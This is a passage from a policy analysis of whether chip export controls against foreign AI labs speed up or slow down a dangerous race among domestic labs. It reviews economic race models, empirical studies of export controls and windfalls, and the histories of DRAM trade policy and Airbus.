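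These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three competing labs would put half their compute into research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to explain that much research, given the assumed danger, but it can't show that real labs are racing.

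If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for three labs is only 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and disregard for danger to others would already push the labs past 50%. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

Gan states other limits of the model. Each lab picks one research share and keeps to it, so it cannot respond when a rival pulls ahead. Safety effort is fixed, compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, and the model does not count revenue from customers during the period. This last limit matters most for denial, which works partly through what customers pay.

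### Taking a foreign lab out of the race

Gan's model does not include foreign rivals, so applying its formula to technology controls goes beyond the paper. The calculations here assume that the controlled rival is a fourth lab, equal to each of the three home labs, and that a control removes it entirely. They keep r at 0.25% and κ at 0.075 a month.

| | Gain to a lab from arriving a month earlier | Hurdle if the industry's total danger is fixed | Hurdle if the danger per lab is fixed |
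|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs, prize of 3B | 2.66% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Three labs, prize of 3B | 2.75% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Three labs, prize of 4B | 3.11% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Three labs, prize of 5.8B | 3.55% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Three labs, prize of 3B, each business worth a third more | 2.39% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

In Gan's main version, removing the fourth lab lowers the hurdle from 10.6% to 8.3%, and the home labs cut the share of their compute that goes to research from 95% to 50%. But a home lab's gain from speed rises slightly, from 2.66% to 2.75%, so these results are weaker evidence that controls ease the race than they first appear.

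The relief comes from the main version's assumption that the industry's total danger at any given pace is the same however many labs there are. When four labs become three, each remaining lab's share of that danger rises from a quarter to a third, which gives it more reason to be careful. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, not to describe how danger really changes with the number of labs.

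Under the paper's other assumption, each lab's danger stays the same when another lab leaves. Removing the fourth lab then raises the hurdle slightly, from about 8.0% to 8.3%. This assumption seems closer to what denial does, since taking chips away from a Chinese lab does not make OpenAI's training runs more dangerous. Total risk can still fall, because there is one fewer lab that could cause a catastrophe. In Gan's calibrated cases, with one to five labs, total risk rises with every lab added.

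The size of the prize matters as much. In the main version, the relief disappears if denial also raises the prize from 3B to about 5.8B. A transfer from the excluded lab would not raise it that far. If the fourth lab's business, worth B, passed to the eventual winner, the prize would be 4B and the hurdle 9.3%, still below where it started. The four labs together stood to gain 7B, made up of the prize and four businesses worth B each. To cancel the relief, that total would have to grow by about a quarter, with the winner taking all the growth as well as the fourth lab's business. In the case with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize would have to reach about 10B.

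If the three home labs instead shared the fourth lab's business equally, whoever won the prize, the hurdle would fall to 7.2%. That is lower than with four labs under either assumption about danger. The effect therefore depends on how the home labs divide the gain. They hurry if only the winner gets it, but if every lab keeps a share, each has more to lose in a catastrophe. In the earlier example with two home labs, denial raised both labs' profits equally, which is closer to the safer case.

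The real industry has five leading home labs, not three. Removing a sixth equal lab would lower the hurdle from 14.0% to 12.5%, but no lab's pace would change, because at either level the labs would already be putting every chip they could into research.

A Chinese lab may also be behind the home labs. If the fourth lab in the example was a year behind the other three, each of those three already gained 2.73% from arriving a month earlier, almost the same as it would gain if the fourth lab did not exist. As in the patent races, holding back a rival that was already behind has little effect on what a home lab gains from speed.

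Denial may also change how the home labs respond when one of them slows down. Gan finds that when one of N labs with equal research shares slows down, the others slow a little if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With four labs and a prize of 3B, they would speed up. With three labs and the same prize, they would ignore a small slowdown, and if the prize rose to 5.8B, they would partly match it. A larger prize can therefore make the labs race harder while making one lab's restraint slightly more effective.

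Full publication is another way to stop the race in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Technology controls make full publication harder to use, because the findings would also reach the foreign rival.

### When two labs can hold back together

The labs in Gan's model cannot punish a lab that breaks a promise to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and preparation, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is beyond the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own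 capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases, with α greater than β.

The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race at full speed from the safety threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot last, because either firm would gain by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but both firms racing at full speed whatever happens is not. Between these two values, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

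For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms could either pace or race.

Fudenberg and Koh do not model export controls, but their cutoffs suggest what a control might do. If a protected world market made extra capability more profitable and raised α from 2 to 3, the lower cutoff would rise to 1, and firms facing a constant hazard of 0.9 could no longer sustain pacing. But without a foreign competitor, the home labs may also take more customers from each other, which raises β. Increasing β from 1 to 1.5, with α still at 2, would lower the cutoff to 0.25 and make pacing easier to sustain, because each firm would gain less if they all raced.

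The firms can start level or with one ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader at the safety threshold may move forward only as fast as the threshold does, while the follower catches up at full speed. Once it has caught up, both keep to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a denial control is meant to stop China from catching up. It would therefore prevent the two countries from reaching pacing this way, though two American labs still could.

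Pacing is more likely when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater, or firms are more patient. Labs that expect only a brief lead over China would behave like impatient firms, and so be less likely to pace themselves.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm's newest model stays hidden until release, the firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, pacing then continues only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

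This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. But the teams in their model choose only once. A team can use what it learns to decide how much safety to cut, but it can't respond later to a rival that breaks away.

### More labs and cheaper compute

Denial also affects how much compute each lab has. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

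If American labs buy all the chips that the controls keep from Chinese labs, fewer labs share the same supply of chips, and the model implies a slower, safer race. But if protected profits attract a new American lab, the number of labs returns to its original level. The model's prediction differs from Gan's partly because each lab in Gan's model brings its own compute, so total compute falls when a lab drops out.

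If total resources grow instead, because chip makers expand or investors put in more money, each firm has more to work with and AGI always arrives sooner. The effect on safety again depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm make AGI safer below a critical number of firms and more dangerous above it.

Above that number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A denial control that brings the number of labs below the critical point could therefore make extra compute helpful rather than dangerous. Nobody has shown whether the present industry is above or below that point.

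The model also gives more reason than Gan's to think that one firm can help by acting alone. If a firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment would be harder to make if shareholders or the government expected the firm to use its protection from foreign rivals to win the race.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at the price of compute, which denial may lower for American labs. Labs in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The result depends on three quantities:

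- a, the percentage by which safety rises when a lab puts 1% more compute into it
- b, the percentage by which performance rises when a lab puts 1% more compute into it
- θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%

For identical labs, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than a/b, and otherwise does not. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and a lab has odds of 4 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. If it doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance, the odds fall to about 2.8 to 1 when θ is 2, but rise to about 4.8 to 1 when θ is 0.5. If the share of compute spent on safety stays the same, larger training runs can therefore be more or less dangerous, depending on how quickly the safety problem grows with the model. Jensen and colleagues note that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

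Denial does not change the price equally for every competitor, so their results on unequal prices also matter. A small price advantage for one lab can reduce overall safety. If the advantage grows so large that the other lab cannot compete, the favoured lab needs to put less into performance, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. If the two competitors are the United States and China, this suggests that partial controls could be worse than either no controls or very strict ones.

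But a chip ban would lower the price of compute for several American labs at once, and they would still be competing with one another. When performance strongly undermines safety, Jensen and colleagues find that halving the price for only the more productive of two labs is safer than halving it for both, and that leaving the price alone is safest of all. They tested these claims numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them. The result about a very large advantage also assumes that a lab wants performance only in order to win. A lab that valued more capable AI for its own sake might not slow down even if it had no close competitor.

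| Model | What it predicts if a control holds a foreign lab back | What decides the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Vickers | Effort falls if the foreign lab was level with the leader, and changes little if it was far behind | Which competitor was closest to the leader |
| Armstrong and colleagues | With capabilities known, the leader takes more care if the foreign lab was second | Whether a larger prize makes losing more costly |
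| Gan, applied to denial | Home labs slow down if the prize stays the same and the industry's total danger is fixed, but speed up slightly if the danger per lab is fixed | How danger depends on the number of labs, and how far the prize grows compared with what every lab keeps |
| Fudenberg and Koh, applied to denial | Pacing becomes harder if capability pays better, and easier if the home labs take more customers from each other | Whether α or β rises more |
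| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The race becomes slower and safer if fewer labs share the same resources | Whether new labs enter and, if resources grow, whether the number of labs is below the critical point |
| Jensen and colleagues | Cheaper compute at home can raise or lower safety | Whether θ is greater than a/b |

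## What statistical studies of controls, competition and windfalls found

In the race models, the effect of a denial control depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much the prize grows when a foreign rival falls behind. But economists have estimated how export controls affect companies in the country that imposes them, how innovation responds to foreign competition, and what companies do with unexpected money. None of these studies focuses on frontier AI labs, so their relevance depends on how closely the companies studied resemble those labs.

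### Companies that lost Chinese customers

Most research on the domestic effects of export controls concerns the companies that sell the controlled technology. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had added to the Entity List or one of two similar lists. They compared each supplier, from three years before the listing to three years after, with exporters of similar size in the same industry that had not lost a customer in this way. With this method, called difference-in-differences, researchers attribute a gap between the two groups to the export control if the gap opens only after the listing.

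In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than movements in the wider market would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. Revenue fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison group, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Employment fell by 6.6%, and banks reduced their term loans to these companies and charged them more.

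Capital spending did not fall, and Crosignani and colleagues think this suggests that the suppliers' long-term opportunities had changed little. They did not estimate the effect on research and development (R&D). The company accounts they used end in 2022, so they hardly cover the AI chip rules, which began that October. Their main estimates exclude 17 cases in which a later listing hurt the supplier's shares more than the first one did. Leaving these out may make the average harm look larger.

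A chip maker that cannot export might sell more cheaply to American labs, but Crosignani and colleagues found little sign that suppliers redirected their sales. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace their lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. But the researchers counted customers, so they would miss an existing American customer that bought more. An AI chip maker with a queue of American buyers could probably redirect its output more easily than most of these suppliers.

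Losses can also spread beyond the banned sales. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied the 2014 American restriction on exports to Russia. Affected companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

Researchers disagree about whether lost sales lead to less research. In *Decoupling Risks*, a report by the policy institute ITIF, Long (2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose $77 billion a year if they could sell nothing to China, and that their R&D would fall by $14 billion, or 24%. Long assumed that R&D would fall in proportion to revenue, and multiplied the lost revenue by 17.7%, the share of revenue that American chip companies spent on R&D in 2024. The scenario goes far beyond the actual controls. In Long's mildest case, where American companies lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue, R&D falls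 by only about 2%.

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study by Andreas Schumacher for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies. Companies that said the October 2022 controls had affected them spent 68% more on R&D in the next two years than in the previous two, compared with a 27% increase at companies that reported no effect. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies had both raised their R&D spending by about 30%.

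These figures do not show that the 2022 controls encouraged research. The rules covered chips for AI data centres, so the companies they affected were also the ones best placed to profit from the AI boom, as Schumacher points out. Their research might have grown even faster without the controls. The comparison is also small, with 30 companies in three groups.

*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary draft, found less reassuring results among American suppliers in a wider range of industries. After the government listed their Chinese customers, the suppliers' patents fell in value and received fewer citations.

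CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* includes a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed paper. The reply argues that lost sales matter less than whether American companies keep their position against foreign competitors. A company can sell less and still stay ahead if the control slows its rivals more.

All these companies sell controlled products, while the home labs mostly buy them, so a control that hurts a supplier can help a lab. In the earlier example with two home labs, the chip maker lost 100 under a ban and the labs gained 450 between them. The suppliers' losses would hurt the labs mainly if they led to worse chips, and Schumacher's comparison shows no sign that chip research has slowed.

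### American companies whose Chinese rivals faced controls

In *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues come closest to testing how domestic companies respond when a control holds back their foreign rivals. They identified 40 fields of technology in which Chinese companies on the Entity List were among the top innovators or held more than a tenth of the patents. They then compared American companies working mainly in those fields with American companies that had similar patenting histories but worked mainly in other fields.

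The researchers expected that American companies might invest more to win customers from the weakened Chinese firms, but might also lose useful suppliers and research partners. On average, the American companies' patenting did not change significantly, but it fell among companies that had previously worked with Chinese inventors.

The lack of a statistically significant rise in patenting suggests that protection from Chinese rivals does not reliably set off a burst of research at home, but this is weak evidence about AI. Listing a few Chinese companies may leave plenty of foreign competition in a field, and a modest increase in patenting can fail to reach statistical significance. AI labs also keep much of their most valuable work secret instead of patenting it.

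Patent counts also depend on where companies choose to file. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the fields that US restrictions covered, compared with other fields. American companies may have invented just as much but seen less reason to protect their inventions in a market they could no longer serve.

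Controls weaken foreign competition only if the targeted firms fall behind, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. Cao and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies applied for fewer patents, and that companies that had worked with American inventors accounted for the entire drop. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), using data from 2015 to 2022, found no significant change in listed companies' R&D. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that listed companies increased both R&D and patenting.

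An older rule allows a better comparison. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2007 American restrictions on exports to China of goods with both military and civilian uses. Officials had planned to cover 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only products from the 18 dropped categories.

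Importers of the restricted products bought almost 90% less of them from the United States. Yet their R&D rose by 49% and their patenting by 41%, relative to the comparison group. The Chinese companies that supplied them with the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those products. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the 18 partly for having less military relevance.

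The importers were in much the same position as Chinese AI labs today, and their domestic suppliers were in much the same position as Huawei. If these results carry over, the protection that controls give home labs could shrink as Chinese companies do more of their own research. But more research doesn't guarantee that a company keeps up, since some of it may only replace what the company used to buy.

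### The inverted U

If controls weaken foreign competition, the effect on innovation could go either way. *Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Aghion and colleagues studied 311 companies listed in London, using data from 1973 to 1994. They took thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by counting American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often.

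Their explanation depends on whether the companies in an industry are level or one has pulled ahead. Suppose an industry has two companies. If one is a step ahead, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns 40 when competition is weak but only 10 when it is intense, because they undercut each other's prices.

| | Soft competition | Hard competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each company when they are level | 40 | 10 |
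| Gain to a level company from pulling ahead | 60 | 90 |
| Gain to a trailing company from drawing level | 40 | 10 |

Stronger competition gives evenly matched companies more reason to pull ahead, because they earn little profit while they stay level. But it gives a trailing company less reason to catch up, because catching up would only put it in a price war. The overall effect depends on how many industries are in each situation. When competition is weak, trailing companies have good reason to catch up and evenly matched ones have less reason to pull ahead, so more industries are evenly matched and extra competition tends to raise innovation. When competition is strong, some companies soon pull ahead and the ones behind make little effort to catch up, so extra competition tends to reduce innovation.

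For home labs level with one another, a denial control could resemble a move from hard to soft competition. Each lab would earn more without leading, so its gain from pulling ahead would fall from 90 to 60. A home lab that had fallen behind would have more reason to catch up, since its gain would rise from 10 to 40.

But this assumes that the leader still earns 100. If the control also brought the leader customers around the world and raised its profit to 140, the gain from pulling ahead would be 100, compared with 90 before the control. If the home labs also cut prices so far that level labs still earned only 10, the gain would be 130. Protection therefore gives level labs less reason to hurry only if it raises their profits by more than it raises the leader's.

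Other data do not always show the same curve. A follow-up by Aamir Hashmi (2013) found that innovation among listed American manufacturers fell slightly as competition increased. Profit margins are also an awkward measure of competition, because a successful innovation raises them. Aghion and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying changes that came from outside the companies, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market.

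### Chinese imports in Europe and America

The growth of Chinese manufacturing let economists study foreign competition more directly. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016), Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied companies in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. Companies that faced more Chinese competition patented more, adopted more information technology and became more productive.

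To test whether the imports were the cause, the researchers used the removal of European quotas, mainly on textiles and clothing, after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They attributed about 14% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese competition. Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau (2021) re-examined the data and disputed the finding on patents.

David Autor and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, found the opposite in the United States, where manufacturers that faced larger increases in Chinese imports produced fewer patents and spent less on R&D. Patenting fell more among companies that had been less profitable to begin with.

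The inverted U offers one way to reconcile these results. If American industries were already more competitive than European ones, extra competition may mostly have reduced the profits that paid for research. The studies also cover different industries. The European quota test relies on textiles and clothing, while fields such as electronics and chemicals produce a large share of American patents.

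Another explanation, which Liu, Ruan and Zheng discuss in their review of this research, is that imports can leave skilled workers and equipment stuck in a company with too little to do. If cheap Chinese shirts take a clothing company's customers, the company gives up little by having its designers work on a new fabric, so it might innovate more even though its profits have fallen.

A denial control removes foreign competition, whereas these experiments added it. Research at the home labs should increase if they resemble the American manufacturers and decrease if they resemble the European companies.

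The American case seems closer to that of the AI labs. The labs already compete hard at home, and demand for their researchers and chips leaves few idle for new projects. But the American manufacturers probably cut research because their profits fell, and a lab whose investors cover its costs would not have to. The American results may therefore overstate how much research the labs would add if Chinese competition weakened.

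Chinese AI labs also differ from the factories in these studies in that they compete on price but sell a technically advanced product. Bloom and colleagues found that imports from developed countries had no significant effect on European innovation, so the effect of Chinese clothing imports may be a poor guide to the effect of Chinese AI models.

Controls could also affect innovation by leaving home labs with more customers abroad. Liu, Ruan and Zheng cite studies of companies that gained easier access to foreign markets. Alla Lileeva and Daniel Trefler (2010) found that Canadian factories became more productive and developed more new products when lower tariffs encouraged them to export. Paula Bustos (2011) found that Argentine companies invested more in technology after Brazil cut its tariffs. In other research they cite, including work by Aghion, companies that were already productive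 or did a lot of research responded most strongly to growing export demand.

This supports the idea that a protected world market would lead the home labs to invest more, but investing more in response to a larger market does not necessarily mean they are racing.

### What companies do with unexpected money

Controls may also bring labs a windfall. James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, studied more than 1,300 listed American high-tech companies between 1990 and 2004. At companies listed for 15 years or less, R&D rose when they brought in more cash from their business or sold more shares. At older companies, neither made a significant difference. The effect at young companies was large enough to explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s.

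However, cash often arrives just as a company's prospects improve, and better prospects would lead it to do more research anyway. An American tax holiday in 2004 came closer to a pure windfall. For a limited time, companies could bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of about 5% instead of 35%. The government wanted them to invest the money in the United States and barred them from spending it on dividends or share buybacks.

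Dhammika Dharmapala, Fritz Foley and Kristin Forbes (2011), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, found that the money companies brought home from abroad did not increase domestic investment, employment or R&D. Payments to shareholders rose by 60 to 92 cents for each extra dollar brought home. A company could obey the rules by spending the foreign money on projects it had already planned, then giving shareholders the money it had set aside for those projects.

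Michael Faulkender and Mitchell Petersen (2012) studied the same tax holiday in *Investment and Capital Constraints* and reached a partly different conclusion. They found that companies short of capital put most of the money into domestic investment, with little change in payments to shareholders. But companies with no such shortage brought home most of the money, and their investment did not rise. Both studies suggest that a windfall does little for research at a company that could already pay for what it wanted to do.

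Managers do not always pass spare money to shareholders. In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?*, Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer (1994) studied eleven companies that had received large sums from lawsuits. The money did not improve the companies' investment opportunities, yet managers tended to spend it in ways that kept the company independent and themselves in charge. Eleven companies are too few to establish a general rule, but AI leaders who want above all to be first might likewise spend a windfall on that goal.

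### From hundreds of companies to a handful of labs

OpenAI and Anthropic look more like the young companies in these studies, since they have relied on outside money to grow. Google and Meta, which earn large profits from other businesses, look more like the rich multinationals. On this evidence, a windfall from controls would raise research more at OpenAI and Anthropic than at Google and Meta.

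But a lab that can raise huge sums from investors is not short of money the way a small technology company was in 1995. A control may affect such a lab mostly by changing how much investors expect it to earn. The young companies' research depended on selling shares as well as on cash from customers, so investors who expect a control to raise a lab's profits could finance a race before any extra profit arrives.

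These studies give the most support to the third of the five links between denial and a more dangerous race, which is that labs put their gains into capabilities. Larger markets have led to more research, and so has extra cash at young companies. The evidence on the first link is mixed, because some Chinese companies responded to controls by innovating more. There is little evidence on the second, because the supplier studies do not trace what the suppliers' customers at home gained. There is none on the last two, because R&D spending and patents do not measure the pace the labs would choose together or how much care they take.

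The same methods would be hard to apply to the labs themselves. To estimate a control's effect, economists need similar companies that it did not affect. The chip rules changed the position of every leading American lab at the same time, and when one lab speeds up, the others may respond. Even with full access to the labs' accounts, researchers would have no unaffected lab for comparison.

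## What earlier champions did when rivals were held back

Economists can use data on hundreds of companies to tell whether research rose after a windfall, but not why any one company spent the money as it did. It is easier to trace how managers used the profits from a government rule within a single industry, whether for factories, share buybacks or new products. Like frontier AI, the memory chip, airliner, satellite and telecom equipment industries have few sellers and high development costs, and governments care which country's companies win.

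Only the satellite and telecom cases involve denial controls. In memory chips, the United States made foreign rivals charge more, and in airliners, European governments paid for a new competitor. The chip and airliner cases are still informative because each shifted large profits among a few firms whose later choices are well documented.

### Memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data a computer is working on. One maker's DRAM is nearly interchangeable with another's, and each generation sells for only a few years, so a company has little time to earn back what it spent on research and factories. By the early 1980s, Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba led the market. Demand then slumped. Over 1985 and 1986, American memory makers lost $2 billion and their Japanese competitors reportedly lost $4 billion, according to a Tech Monitor article defending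 the trade agreement that followed. By the end of 1985, Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies still selling DRAMs on the open market.

Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, describes the agreement that the United States and Japan reached in July 1986. Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips in the United States for less than a "fair" price, which the Commerce Department calculated every quarter from each company's costs. In a secret letter, Japan also acknowledged that the American industry expected foreign companies to win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years.

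MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, raised export prices by getting companies to sell fewer chips. It issued forecasts that served as production targets, and companies that ignored them risked delays to their export licences. At first, chips stayed cheap elsewhere in Asia, and traders reportedly smuggled them into the United States through Canada and Mexico. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so at a price difference of $2 a chip, one trip was worth more than $40,000. In April 1987, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods for breaches of the agreement, and the companies began to follow MITI more closely.

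The price of a DRAM usually falls sharply after its introduction, but the price of the 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, partly because demand from computer makers surged. The same price floors covered EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, but their price did not jump. Intel and other American companies had never left the EPROM market, and Japanese companies held a much smaller share of it than of the DRAM market. The price floors therefore created a large rent only where the companies they covered dominated the market.

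Most of the gains went to the companies that Washington had set out to restrain. Irwin cites market analysts who put Japanese profits on the one-megabit DRAM at $1.2 billion in 1988. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor guaranteed above-normal profits to memory makers, about 90% of which were Japanese. The floor also gave Japanese computer makers an advantage because it did not apply in Japan. Irwin reports a rough estimate that foreign chip makers gained $835 million and American ones $260 million, while buyers lost $1.2 billion.

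Some of the Japanese profit only made up for earlier losses, so not all of it was rent. The $1.2 billion was less than a third of what Japanese makers had reportedly lost in 1985 and 1986.

#### Where the profits went

Irwin says Japanese makers could have put the money into research, factories and better products, but does not examine whether they did. According to *Flawed Policy*, a 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Brookings Institution economist Kenneth Flamm found in his book *Mismanaged Trade* that MITI, and later the companies themselves, had restricted investment in new capacity to defuse the trade dispute. Other economists argued that Japanese companies had invested too much in DRAMs between 1988 and 1992.

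Parsons (1999), in *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry*, compared the two accounts with what the companies had spent on chip plants and equipment. Adding up the figures for NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu gives:

| Year | Investment in chip plants and equipment (billion yen) | Investment as a share of chip output |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 549 | 30% |
| 1986 | 160 | 11% |
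| 1988 | 315 | 15% |
| 1990 | 473 | 20% |
| 1992 | 283 | 12% |

Investment almost tripled between 1986 and 1990, but the agreement may have had little to do with the increase. Although one would expect such a rise if the companies were spending their windfall on new factories, they had invested more in 1984, when there was no price floor. Chip makers generally build when demand is strong, as it was in both 1984 and 1988.

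Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, less than doubled its investment between 1986 and 1990, while Fujitsu increased its investment more than sixfold. Parsons thinks Toshiba's record fits Flamm's account of restraint and NEC's does not. But Toshiba had also cut its investment the least during the slump, so it had less to restore. The investment figures exclude research and cover all chips, of which memory made up about 30%.

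New generations of memory did not arrive much faster either. *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008) lists when companies first produced each generation commercially. The generations from the 64-kilobit chip to the 64-megabit chip date from 1980, 1983, 1986, 1989, 1991 and 1994. Each came three years after the one before, except the 1991 generation, which followed the profits of 1988 and came after two. At most, the windfall seems to have brought one new chip forward by about a year.

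#### Less rivalry in Japan, more from Korea

The Japanese makers probably competed less fiercely with one another after the agreement. Baldwin (1990), in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, argues that the price floor forced them to reduce capacity and turned the market into a cartel. Irwin reports that DRAM prices in the United States stayed well above the official minimum even after MITI began to intervene less in 1989, which suggests the companies had learned to restrain themselves. Their output moved closer to what they would have chosen together, which is the opposite of racing.

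But high prices also attracted competitors outside the arrangement. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, notes that South Korean and Taiwanese companies took advantage of the restrictions on Japanese sales. Between 1987 and 1991, Korea's share of the DRAM market rose from 3% to almost 19%, while Japan's fell from nearly 80% to 57%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. In 1992, Samsung expected to invest $1.3 billion in chip production, almost as much as its chip sales the year before. The newspaper also reports that growing Korean exports lowered prices and kept Japanese companies from earning a full return on their investments.

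Customers helped this along. When Chin Dae-Je left IBM's chip laboratory in 1987 to work on chips in Korea, IBM paid him a two-month bonus. He recalled being told that IBM wanted a strong competitor to break Japan's hold on memory chips. He later led the Samsung team that developed a 16-megabit chip.

The agreement alone does not explain Korea's rise. Samsung and its Korean rivals belonged to conglomerates that could pay for years of investment, and their government covered more than half the cost of some joint research. By 2008, Japan's share of the DRAM market had fallen to around 10%. Chuma and Hashimoto attribute Japan's decline mostly to the growing complexity of chips and factories and to the collapse of DRAM prices in 1996.

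The few American companies still making DRAMs did well. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAMs brought in as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. But none of the companies that had left the business came back. Several of them planned a joint venture, US Memories, in 1989, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few investors and customers would commit to it. Companies that had just seen prices fall and then soar apparently did not expect the high prices to last. American computer makers, who paid those prices, organised against the agreement, and the two governments dropped the price floors when they renewed it in 1991.

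AI labs buy chips, as the computer makers did, but a ban on exports to China may lower chip prices for the labs rather than raise them.

The quality of Japanese chips does not seem to have suffered. Japanese makers stayed ahead in chip design and in the share of usable chips on each wafer, but Samsung overtook them in speed to market and Micron overtook them in cost. By 1997, Micron's 16-megabit chip took up a fifth of the area of the one NEC had presented in 1991, so Micron could make many more chips from the same silicon. Japanese makers may even have focused too much on quality. ScienceBlog's *Japan unable to produce low cost memory for personal computers* describes a report by Takashi Yunogami, who traced their troubles to a culture of perfection that developed around chips for mainframe computers.

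### Airliners

Airbus started building airliners in the early 1970s as a consortium of European companies. European governments lent it much of the money to develop each new aircraft. Airbus repaid these loans, known as launch aid, from sales revenue, so it would owe less if an aircraft sold badly. Boeing complained that the subsidies were unfair, and Irwin and Pavcnik's *Airbus versus Boeing revisited* describes a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe to limit them.

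Launch aid helped Airbus enter an industry that American companies had dominated, rather than holding Boeing back directly. Baldwin and Krugman report that Airbus first succeeded commercially in the late 1970s with the A300, a medium-range wide-body aircraft. Klepper, describing their simulation of Airbus's entry, explains that the company was new to the industry but the first to build an aircraft for this part of the market. Boeing's competing 767 came years later.

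The governments tied their money to particular aircraft, so Airbus had to spend it on development. Firms that earn extra profit because a control denies technology to their foreign rivals do not have to spend it on development.

Airlines gained Airbus as a supplier but lost two older ones. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. By then Airbus and Boeing made almost all of the world's large passenger jets. High development costs kept others out, but the two companies still competed hard for each other's customers.

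#### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

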